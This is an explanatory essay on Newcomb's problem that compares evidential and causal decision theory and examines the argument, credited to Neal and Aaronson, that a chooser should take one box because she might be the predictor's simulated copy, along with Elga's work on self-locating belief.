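# Simulation and reflective consistency as reasons for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

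## What is Newcomb's problem, and what do one-boxers disagree about?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. A person must choose between taking one box and taking two, after someone very good at predicting her choices has decided how much money to put inside. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

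People who would take one box also disagree with each other about why. Their disagreement is easier to follow once you know the problem and the two standard ways of reasoning about it.

### The set-up

Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being, perhaps from another planet with a more advanced science, who has often predicted your choices correctly and has never, as far as you know, got one wrong. In front of you are two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Things happen in this order:

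1. The predictor forecasts which of the two you will do.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box. If the forecast is two-boxing, the predictor leaves it empty.
3. You choose, knowing all of these rules but not the forecast, and you keep whatever is in the boxes you take.

That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
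|---|---|---|
| **You take the closed box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick excluded backward causation, so nothing you do at step 3 can alter step 2. He also ruled that the closed box stays empty if the predictor expects you to choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states several conditions that most authors leave implicit. You have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and you may change your mind. You care only about the money. You play only once, so you have no reason to build a reputation or set an example. Without these conditions, you could have mundane reasons to take one box, and the problem would no longer be interesting.

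### The evidential calculation

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that it forecasts a choice correctly, and suppose R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. How much should you expect to win from each choice?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best, whether or not the act causes that outcome. To apply it, you suppose that you have performed the act, ask how likely each outcome would then be, and take the average of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. A one-boxer wins the million if the predictor got her right and nothing otherwise. A two-boxer has the $1,000 for certain, and has the million as well only if the predictor got her wrong. So the two expected values, in dollars, are:

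- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9, one-boxing comes to 900,000 and two-boxing to 101,000. Under EDT you should take one box, and the gap is large.

The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. One-boxing has the higher value whenever

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

Moving the terms in R to one side gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor who does very slightly better than a coin toss is enough. David Lewis, a philosopher who helped to develop the rival causal theory, gave the general form of this result in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979). The threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. Here r is 0.001. Raising the open box to $100,000 makes r 0.1, which moves the threshold only to 0.55. Lewis's version also covers a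 predictor who is more accurate about one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse, because the threshold applies to the average of the two accuracies.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6. But at that accuracy the evidential expected value is 600,000 for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both, and Neal thinks many people would take one. Several authors since Nozick have used an accuracy of 90%.

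The probabilities in these sums are the chooser's own credences, or degrees of belief. Someone who is as confident of rain as of a fair coin landing heads has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The chooser may use the predictor's success rate, R, in the calculation only if her credence that the predictor got *her* right, given what she chooses, is also R. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the two differ. A predictor with a 99% success rate asks a contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the closed box is empty before she decides, so she can't apply the 99% figure to her own case. In a proper Newcomb problem, nothing you know about yourself gives you a reason to think the predictor is better or worse at forecasting you than at forecasting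 other people.

### The causal calculation

An event can be evidence for something without causing it. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and see heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to show the distinction between evidence and causation that EDT leaves aside. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is evidence of what the closed box contains but has no effect on the contents.

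Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Since your choice cannot affect the closed box, your credence that the million is there has to be the same in both halves of the calculation. Call that credence q. Then the values are:

- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000, which simplifies to q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

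The expected value of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever probability q you give to the million being there. For example, if q = 0.9, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 901,000, and if q = 0.1, they are worth 100,000 and 101,000. The predictor's accuracy R does not appear in the comparison, so under CDT you should take both boxes however good the predictor is.

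You can reach the same verdict without probabilities by reading down the columns of the table. If the predictor expected one-boxing, taking two boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If the predictor expected two-boxing, taking two pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. An act that does better than another in every state *dominates* it, and it seems perverse to choose a dominated act.

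Dominance is safe to use when the act has no influence on the state, but it can fail otherwise. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She overlooks that studying affects whether she passes. Two-boxers point out that Newcomb's problem is designed so that the act has no influence on the state.

Some philosophers think that if the predictor is certain to be right, the choice is simply between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and taking one box is plainly rational. Causal decision theorists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that even then a one-boxer leaves with $1,000 less than she would have had by taking both. They respond to the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by saying that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrational people.

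### Newcomb-style problems and the twins

A decision is Newcomb-style if something you want depends on a forecast of your choice, or on the choice of an agent who resembles you, and your choice causes neither. The boxes and the alien aren't essential. Whenever the reliability of the forecast or the resemblance exceeds the evidential threshold, EDT and CDT recommend opposite choices.

The best-known example without a predictor is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. In this version, the two are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. Your choice is therefore strong evidence that your twin is choosing the same way, even though you cannot affect your twin's decision.

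Lewis argued that this is literally Newcomb's problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. Your four possible payoffs are the same as in the table above, with "your twin leaves the thousand" in place of "the predictor expected one-boxing".

He argues in steps that the difference between a twin and a predictor does not matter. Making the forecast in advance is one good way to ensure that your choice cannot affect it, but a forecast made at the same moment or afterwards would do as well, provided you could not influence it. Nobody has to form a belief about what you will do, either. A machine could pay out the million or withhold it according to some process that merely *could* have served as a basis for prediction, such as watching what a replica of you does in a replica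 of your situation. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice. That person is usually only a rough replica, but the roughness does not matter, because the average reliability only has to exceed 0.5005.

The two calculations carry over unchanged. If your credence that your twin chooses as you do is 0.9, leaving the thousand has an evidential value of $900,000, against $101,000 for taking it. Causally, taking it gains you $1,000 whatever your twin does. Lewis took the causal side in both problems and held that anyone's view of one should match their view of the other. He also thought that because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, the twin case makes it harder to dodge the question, as people often do, by refusing to trust intuitions about cases so unlike real life.

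### One act, different reasons

An act is something you do once, such as leaving the open box on the table this afternoon. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. You have it before the occasion arises, and you may never act on it. You can also act against it, as when an honest person tells a lie. The predictor has to work from what you are like before you choose, so your disposition to one-box can cause it to fill the closed box, but your act of one-boxing comes too late to do so.

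According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists, who favor two-boxing, may accept that someone who expects to face the problem would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, while still holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether this combination of views is stable.

One-boxers all take only the closed box and leave the thousand. Those who accept EDT may feel they need no reason beyond the correlation between choice and forecast. Many people find the correlation alone unsatisfying and look for some fact about the chooser or the predictor that makes leaving the thousand sensible. They disagree about what that fact is, and this can affect what they choose, because a reason that holds for one kind of predictor may fail for another. Neal, for example, would take one box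 if the predictor ran an accurate simulation of his thoughts, but both boxes if it relied on statistics about people like him. The reason can also matter if you may look inside the closed box before you choose. Advocates of EDT and CDT widely agree that you should then take both boxes, but someone who one-boxes because she would have wanted, beforehand, to be the kind of person who one-boxes may well disagree.

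One-boxers have defended three accounts of why one-boxing is rational. On the simulation account, which some writers call computationalist, you may be a copy inside the predictor's model, in which case your choice helps to determine what goes into the box. On the reflective-consistency account, an agent choosing its own way of deciding would choose to be a one-boxer. On the shared-computation account, your choice and the prediction both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not that computation is conscious anywhere but in you. The Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* gives a version of this third account.

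## How does the argument that you may be the simulation work?

Nozick did not explain how his predictor works, and defenders of the simulation account think the explanation changes the problem. An obvious way to predict a person's choice is to build a copy of her, put the copy in the same situation and watch what it chooses. If the predictor does this, two choosers face the boxes at different times, and neither can tell from her own thoughts which one she is. The copy's choice decides whether the million goes into the closed box.

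### Who thought of it

Lewis came close to this argument in 1979. He called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", and he allowed the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. As a two-boxer, he reasoned that taking the thousand does not affect whether you get the million. That reasoning applies to a chooser who knows she isn't the replica, but Lewis did not ask how she would know. Neal finds it strange that several authors have described detailed simulations of the chooser without noticing that the chooser might be the simulation.

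At least four people noticed the argument, apparently independently. Radford Neal, a statistician, wrote a paper on it in about 1986, which the journal *Mind* rejected. His *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) includes the argument in a longer discussion of how to reason about your own place in the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought of it around 2002 and put it on his blog in November 2005. A blogger called Count Iblis posted a version the following month. Later, a mathematics student new to the web forum LessWrong worked the argument out again in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, and Neal left a comment pointing to the earlier statements.

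### Why an accurate predictor might need a copy of you

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines someone agonising in front of the boxes. Her mind wanders to a summer camp counsellor who once scolded her about some candy bars. She counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, an odd number, and decides on one box. She could have based the choice on almost any other memory, so a predictor that could reliably forecast it would have to be able to forecast everything else about her too.

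Aaronson calls the forecasting problem "you-complete". He borrows "complete" from computer science, where it describes a problem whose solution would be enough to solve every other problem in its class. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so by that definition a reliable predictor contains a copy of you. He compares this copy to a perfect simulation of multiplication, which is itself multiplication. You can't check that you are real by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same and feels the same.

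One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only how many boxes you take, which might involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make that choice depend on any other part. A second reader doubted that people can base a decision on anything they like. The first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could simply check whether you had heard of it and accepted it.

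These objections somewhat weaken the claim that every good forecast needs a copy. Someone could decide by counting letters, so a predictor that is right about everyone must also predict the choices of people who do. But that doesn't show that it needs a full copy of someone who made up her mind years ago and never wavers.

Neal makes a narrower claim. He argues that to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor must also be right about people who waver, and a waverer's choice may depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Statistics about other people can't predict such details, since nobody else has had quite the same brain, so he concludes that the predictor must simulate her thoughts and the room she is sitting in. Neal doubts that physics permits a perfect simulation of a human being, but assumes a close one for the sake of the argument.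 In 2006 he also argued that, since the problem excludes backward causation, anyone who thinks near-perfect prediction is possible without simulation should at least hint at how.

### The order of events

With a predictor of this kind, things happen in the following order:

1. The predictor scans the original's brain and body.
2. It runs the copy, faster than real time, in a simulated room with two simulated boxes. The copy believes that the predictor has already made its forecast, and she chooses.
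3. If the copy took one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real closed box. If she took both, it leaves the box empty.
4. The original walks into the real room, chooses, and keeps the contents of whatever she takes.

The copy chooses before the predictor fills the box, and its choice causes what the predictor does. The original chooses afterwards, so its choice has no effect on the closed box. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks "who's to say that you're not 'actually' the simulation?" He can add that if you are, your decision affects the predictor through ordinary causation.

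Neither chooser influences anything earlier, which answers a commenter on the LessWrong post who objected that a theory which lets a choice influence an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The only unusual feature is that the person deliberating doesn't know whether she is at step 2 or step 4. A reply there compares this with milder ignorance about who you are, such as knowing that you descend from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or great-grandchild.

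People also often have to act without knowing whether someone else has already decided. Suppose you are considering writing a letter to support a friend's job application, but you don't know whether the committee has met. The letter may get her the job if the committee hasn't met, but otherwise you waste an hour. A causal decision theorist weighs the two possibilities by how likely she thinks they are, and she can do the same with the boxes without any change to CDT.

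A reader of Aaronson's blog jokingly suggested taking one box in case you are the copy, which would leave the original free to take both. This fails because the original would have to know that she was the original. She has the same thoughts as the copy and no more information, so if the copy takes one box for this reason, the original very probably will too.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would want you to take both. Neal answers that if you are the copy, your friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take one box. This reply seems right only if the friend is as unsure as you are whether the room is real, because a friend who knew he was beside the original would still favour taking both.

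### The causal advantage of one-boxing

The table below gives the payoffs in Neal's 2026 analysis. Every figure is money the *original* receives, because Neal assumes the copy wants the original to do well.

| | You are the original, and the copy took one box | You are the original, and the copy took both | You are the copy, and the original will take one box | You are the copy, and the original will take both |
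|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Gain from taking one** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better in the two columns where you are the original, and one-boxing is better in the two where you are the copy. Neither act dominates, so the dominance argument for two-boxing fails and a causal decision theorist has to calculate expected values.

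The bottom row makes this easy. What you gain by taking one box depends on which chooser you are, but not on what the other one does. Let s be your self-locating credence, meaning your degree of belief that you are the copy. Then the causal advantage of one-boxing, in dollars, is

s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000.

Neal sets s, the probability that you are the simulation, at 1/2 because there is one original and one copy, and he assumes that nothing you know, including your choice, favours one over the other. The expected advantage of one-boxing is then 500,000 − 500 = 499,500. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the same figure in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

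The LessWrong post also uses a credence of 1/2, and assumes that the other chooser is equally likely to take one box or two. The table then gives an expected value of 750,250 for one-boxing and 250,750 for two-boxing, which again differ by 499,500. The extra assumption affects both totals but not the difference between them.

You don't have to think it at all likely that you are the copy. One-boxing has the advantage whenever

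s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000,

which rearranges to 1,001,000 × s > 1,000, or s > 1/1001. A credence of one in a hundred is ample, and gives an advantage of 10,000 − 990 = 9,010. The threshold is so low because the copy has a million dollars at stake and the original only a thousand. If the open box held $100,000 instead, s would have to exceed 1/11.

Because the threshold is low, the argument can still work even if you doubt that the predictor simulates people. Neal sets such doubts aside and supposes that you know it does. But if you think there is only a 1% chance that it does, and that you would then be as likely to be the copy as the original, your credence that you are the copy is about 0.005. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by roughly $4,000. Writers disagree about how to set s when the predictor may not run a copy. For a predictor that simulates you on the toss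 of a fair coin, Cooper and colleagues report that the two main approaches give 1/4 and 1/3, both far above the threshold.

### Why the evidential advantage is about twice as large

Under EDT you should also take one box here, but by a different margin, because EDT treats your choice as evidence about what the other chooser does. If the predictor's accuracy is R, you should expect the other chooser to match you with probability R, whichever of the two you are.

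Keep s at 1/2. If you both take one box, the original gets $1,000,000. If you both take two, she gets $1,000. If you choose differently, she gets either $1,001,000 or nothing, depending on which of you took one box, and since you are equally likely to be either chooser, this averages $500,500. So the evidential expected values are:

- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500
- two-boxing: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

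The last terms cancel, so the advantage of one-boxing is 999,000 × R, or 899,100 when R = 0.9. The threshold of 0.5005 from the ordinary evidential calculation no longer applies, because the advantage is positive for any R above zero.

When R is close to 1, the evidential advantage is close to 999,000, about twice the causal figure of 499,500. The two calculations measure different things. Suppose both choosers switch from two boxes to one. The copy's switch puts $1,000,000 in the closed box, and the original's switch gives up $1,000, so the original ends up $999,000 better off. In the causal calculation you count only the effect of your own switch. You are equally likely to be either chooser, so you average a gain of $1,000,000 and a loss of $1,000, which gives 499,500. In the evidential calculation you also count your switch as evidence that the other chooser has probably switched too.

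If R were 0.5, your choice would be no evidence about the other chooser's, and the evidential advantage would be 999,000 × 0.5 = 499,500. This equals the causal advantage, which does not depend on R.

The causal calculation works only if you treat the original and the copy as two people who make two decisions. In his blog post, Aaronson blurs this distinction by writing as though they were one person. By 2013 he describes two entities, "tethered together" and with common interests, which is closer to Neal's view. Cooper and colleagues use the same distinction to separate the simulation account from the shared-computation account. On the simulation account, you can influence either the prediction or the physical choice of boxes, depending on which chooser you are, whereas on the shared-computation account you influence both.

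### Is a possible simulation sufficient for one-boxing, or also necessary?

People who discuss this argument often confuse the claim that you should take one box if you may be the copy (possible simulation is *sufficient*) with the claim that you have no good reason to take one box unless you may be the copy (possible simulation is *necessary*). The calculations above support only the first claim, and they don't apply to a predictor that copies nobody.

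One of Aaronson's readers pointed out a gap in the argument in 2005. He granted that a predictor could be powerful enough to justify one-boxing without breaking the laws of physics, but found it much more doubtful that a predictor *needs* to be that powerful. Aaronson answered that it must be able to predict your choice and anything else the choice might depend on, and that it must therefore create another instance of you, at least at the moment of choosing.

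That answer concerns what predictors need to be accurate, which is separate from whether you need a simulation for one-boxing to be rational. You could agree that only a simulation can reach 99.99% accuracy, and still think it rational to take one box against a predictor who is right 80% of the time and simulates no one. You would then reject the claim that simulation is necessary for one-boxing to be rational, as most people who accept EDT would.

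Neal holds both claims, which is why he takes one box only against a simulator. In 2006 he wrote that he would find the case for two boxes convincing if it were not for the question of how the predictor is so accurate. Aaronson seems to hold both too, since he calls himself a one-boxer and says this argument is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. But his definition of "you" rules out a reliable predictor without a copy of you, so he doesn't have to decide what to do about one.

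*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues, tentatively, only that the possibility of being the simulation is a sufficient reason to take one box, not that it is a necessary one. It does not claim that a pure CDT agent would really behave this way. Still, a reader who already accepts CDT and has no other reason to take one box will reach Neal's conclusion and take both boxes when she is sure that nobody has simulated her.

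Cooper and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that even if the predictor runs no literal simulation, perhaps you should think that you might be the prediction. Their reason is that whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction matches what you do. Anyone who accepts this can extend the causal argument to such predictors. But it is much harder to believe that you might be a line in a forecaster's notebook than that you might be a detailed simulation of a brain.

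Neal uses his two claims together against EDT. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect, and many people treat that attraction as evidence for EDT over CDT. But if near-perfect prediction requires a simulation, a causal decision theorist also takes one box in those cases, so the attraction no longer favours either theory. This argument requires the copy to be something you could turn out to be. A two-boxer who thinks a simulation has no thoughts or experiences can accept every figure in the table and still take both boxes, because her credence that she is the copy is zero.

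## What must be true of the copy for that argument to succeed?

The $499,500 advantage of one-boxing depends on four assumptions about the copy. The copy must be conscious, or you could not be it. You must be unable to tell whether you are the copy or the original. The copy must care whether the original gets the money. And for the argument to cover every highly accurate predictor, accurate prediction must require a copy this detailed. People have doubted all four, though some of the doubts weaken the argument much more than others.

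### The copy is conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that bodily damage causes and that makes you wince, complain and want it to stop. What the state is made of doesn't matter, just as a mousetrap can be wood or steel as long as it catches mice. If functionalism is true, a program that reproduces all the causal relations among your thoughts has those thoughts too, so the copy really does agonise over the boxes.

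John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering Chinese messages by following the simple rules of a program that appears to understand the language. The man understands none of it, so Searle concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't either. A common reply is that the man and the room together do understand Chinese. Searle's defenders answer that the man could memorise the program and do without the room. Neal (2006), who discusses the argument just before Newcomb's problem, objects that such a man would need at least a billion times the speed and memory of an ordinary person, and we have no idea what else might be going on in his head. This weakens Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that a simulated brain feels anything.

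Suppose the copy is a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves just like a conscious person but has no experiences. You know that you have experiences, so you know you are not the copy, and your self-locating credence s is zero. Neal thinks you should then treat the forecast like one based on statistics about people similar to you, and take both boxes, though he doesn't argue for this. The zombie's choice would still determine what goes into the closed box. That matters on the shared-computation account, but not to a causal decision theorist who is sure she is the original.

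Let f be your credence that a detailed simulation would be conscious, and suppose that if it is, you are as likely to be the copy as the original. Then s, your credence that you are the copy, is about f/2. One-boxing is the better choice if s is above 1/1001, so f has to exceed only about 0.002. This doubt would favor two-boxing only if you were more than 99.8% confident that simulations have no experiences, and few people can be that sure. Even someone who finds Searle's argument fairly persuasive should still take one box.

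Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. A zombie copy would fit that definition, so the definition doesn't settle whether you could turn out to be the copy, even though it seems to avoid the need for a theory of consciousness.

### You cannot tell which chooser you are

Even if the copy is conscious, you may feel certain that you are the original, because you remember your childhood and walking into the building this morning. The best-known argument against trusting such memories is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

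Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his moon base when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, with experiences indistinguishable from his own, and will torture the duplicate unless Dr. Evil surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should therefore surrender.

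Elga's general principle is that if you are sure the world contains several predicaments that would feel just like yours, you should give each of them equal credence. The predicaments can be at different times. For example, O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car and knows he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the earlier waking. Whenever he wakes, he should give 1:00 and 2:00 a credence of 1/2 each. The principle must cover different times to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the copy deliberates before the original does.

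Elga restricts the principle to predicaments within a single possible world. You don't have to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat just because it would feel the same, since you have no reason to think your world contains such a brain. So the principle can set s at 1/2 once you know that the predictor runs a copy, but it doesn't determine how likely the predictor is to run one.

His argument for the principle uses a coin. While a man called Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate both wake in the morning, unable to tell which is which. Elga makes three claims about the credence Al should then have in heads:

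1. It should be 10%, because Al has learned nothing about the coin overnight.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, because the researchers duplicate him either way.
3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Let x be Al's credence that he is Al. Given the first two claims, his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1x, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − x). The last claim then requires that

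0.1x / [0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)] = 0.1,

which is true only when x = 1/2.

To defend the last claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of them wakes up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the researchers put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al goes into the coma. Al's credence in heads was 10% when he went to sleep, and he knew that someone would wake up with these same experiences however the coin landed. So waking gives him no evidence about the coin. One objection is that he remembers being Al as a child, so he should conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that, by this reasoning, whoever woke up would be entitled to announce "I made it!", even though there was a 90% chance that it would be the duplicate.

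This argument isn't quite a proof. Suppose someone thinks Al should trust his memories to some extent, and sets x at 0.9. The left side of the equation is then 0.5, so in the coma story Al should think heads and tails equally likely when he wakes. Elga finds it obvious that Al's credence should stay at 10%, but this is obvious only if you already think he is no more likely to be Al than the duplicate.

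Weatherson (2005) raises other objections in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*. One is that Elga assumes people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence, which some philosophers deny. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that your evidence depends on what you know. If the original knows that she has hands, that fact is part of her evidence, and it rules out her being a simulation without hands. The copy only seems to know that it has hands. Weatherson doesn't think the objection is devastating, because Elga would reject this theory of evidence, but anyone who accepts it can set s at zero. An original who does so will be right about who she is, but the copy will reason the same way and take both boxes, causing the predictor to leave her opaque box empty.

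Weatherson's more technical objection concerns Morgan, who learns that she has infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number. If she gives every number the same credence, each must get zero, yet she is certain that she has some number. This breaks a standard rule of probability called countable additivity, which says that the credences in a list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the credence that one of them is true, even if the list is infinite. Weatherson thinks this is good but not conclusive evidence against Elga's principle. The problem doesn't arise if the predictor runs only finitely many copies.

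The simulation account requires only that s exceed 1/1001, which is a much weaker condition than Elga's principle. A critic who rejects that principle, thinks you should lean towards being the original, and sets s at 0.1 should still take one box. To avoid that conclusion, she has to claim that you can be more than 99.9% sure that you aren't the copy.

Elga is uneasy that his principle could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as he is and each due for torture if it *does* surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a predictor that ran more copies would give you more reason to think that you were one of them.

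### The copy wants the original to have the money

Dr. Evil has a selfish reason to surrender, because if he is the duplicate, he is the one who would be tortured for refusing. The copy in Newcomb's problem has no such reason to take one box. It will never receive any money, and Neal expects the predictor to end the simulation soon after the copy chooses. So the causal argument also works only if the copy cares about what the original gets.

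How much does it have to care? Suppose that, if you are the copy, you value a dollar for the original at c times a dollar for yourself. The causal advantage of one-boxing becomes

s × c × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000,

which is positive whenever

c > (1 − s) × 1,000 / (s × 1,000,000).

If s = 1/2, c has to exceed 0.001, so you need to value the original's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. The threshold rises as you become less confident that you are the copy. If s = 0.01, it is 990/10,000, or about ten cents on the dollar. If c = 0, the copy has no stake in the choice and only the original's possible loss of $1,000 counts, so under CDT you should again take both boxes. Under EDT you should still take one, because your choice is evidence of what the opaque box contains.

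*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that this assumption may be a "failure point", but adds that anyone designing an agent would want it to have this kind of concern. That doesn't give an agent without the concern a reason to take one box.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the copy not to care about the original, since their thoughts are almost identical and the copy is never sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. An indifferent copy would care only about whoever counts as "me", however closely other people resembled it. Philosophers call this kind of concern purely indexical, after words like "me" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them and when. Neal objects that who I am changes from minute to minute, so someone with purely indexical concern would not care about their own future self. Because all the effects of a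 decision lie in the future, they would have no motive to do anything.

This seems too quick. A selfish woman of thirty pays into a pension because she will gradually turn into the seventy-year-old who will draw it, not because the two are alike. They may not have much in common. The copy will never turn into the original. They have the same past up to the moment of the scan, but nothing the copy thinks or feels afterwards will become part of the original's life. So a copy could coherently care about her own future, short as it is, and not care about the original. Before the message arrives, Elga's Dr. Evil might say that he doesn't care what happens to any duplicates of him, and he would seem callous rather than confused.

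Neal's argument therefore works against someone who cares only about her present self, but not against the ordinary kind of egoist. But the simulation account doesn't need egoism to be incoherent. The copy gives up nothing by taking one box. Most people would press a button to give a stranger a million dollars if it cost them nothing, and the original is someone with the copy's own childhood, friends and debts. A chooser who valued a dollar for the original at less than a tenth of a cent for herself would be unusually selfish. Neal also pointed out in 2006 that you may have intended to give the money to charity. You would then want the charity to get it whichever chooser you were, and c would be 1 without any sympathy for the original.

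There may be no original. A being that can simulate people might run the whole scene for its own purposes, with no real boxes. Neal says this worry would be a serious one in a real case, but he sets it aside. If there were no original, nothing would depend on your choice, so the possibility gives you no reason to prefer either act.

### An accurate predictor needs a copy this detailed

Crude methods can predict people fairly well, which is one reason to doubt Aaronson's claim that every useful forecast is "you-complete". *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes a program Aaronson once wrote that asked the user to press the G and H keys in any order and guessed the next key from simple patterns in the earlier ones. It was regularly right about 70% of the time, because people are so bad at behaving randomly. The paper also discusses an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used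 brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds in advance, with about 60% accuracy.

Neither method was applied to Newcomb's problem, but both success rates are well above the evidential threshold of 50.05%. Even so, no chooser would seriously wonder whether she was a program that counts Gs and Hs. So the "you-complete" claim is plausible only for predictors that are nearly always right. Neal adds that a simulation good enough to leave you unsure whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one is unlikely to be right only 70% of the time. The predictor's overall accuracy could still be that low if an assistant sometimes filled the boxes wrongly after an excellent simulation.

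It may also be impossible to make the copy. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state and leave the original undisturbed. Neal concludes that, on currently accepted physics, a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. In classical physics, by contrast, the predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule as precisely as it liked, without disturbing you, and calculate what you would do.

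An imperfect copy might be good enough. If thinking depends only on fairly coarse features of the brain, a predictor could measure those without harming you and get your choice right nearly every time. Neal tentatively thinks a predictor could create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Aaronson calls it a big unsolved scientific question whether brains can be copied well enough for prediction, since we can imagine worlds consistent with known physics in which they can and others in which they can't. He thinks we can escape the puzzles about duplicates only if minds can't be copied, but warns that this is no evidence that they can't.

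If people can't be copied, two-boxers gain less than you might expect. If the "you-complete" claim is also true, and predicting someone near-perfectly requires copying them, then the limit that prevents the copy would also prevent the prediction, and nobody would ever face Nozick's almost infallible predictor.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't rule out an exact copy if the chooser is an artificial intelligence (AI) running on an ordinary digital computer, because engineers design such computers so that their states can be copied exactly. Neal notes that if the AI's surroundings were artificial too, a predictor could run a duplicate on a faster machine and forecast the AI's choice perfectly. He regards this as a different problem from the standard one, which is about how humans should decide, and he doesn't assume that both have the same answer.

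### Do the original and the copy make one decision or two?

If the copy is exact, it is unclear how many choosers there are. Neal asks whether a program and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical surroundings, would be two conscious beings or one. If they are two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also contains two. If they are one, he asks whether a barely perceptible change to some colours in one of the environments would make them two. He leaves these questions open, but if there is only one being, it is hard to see what your credence that you are the copy could mean.

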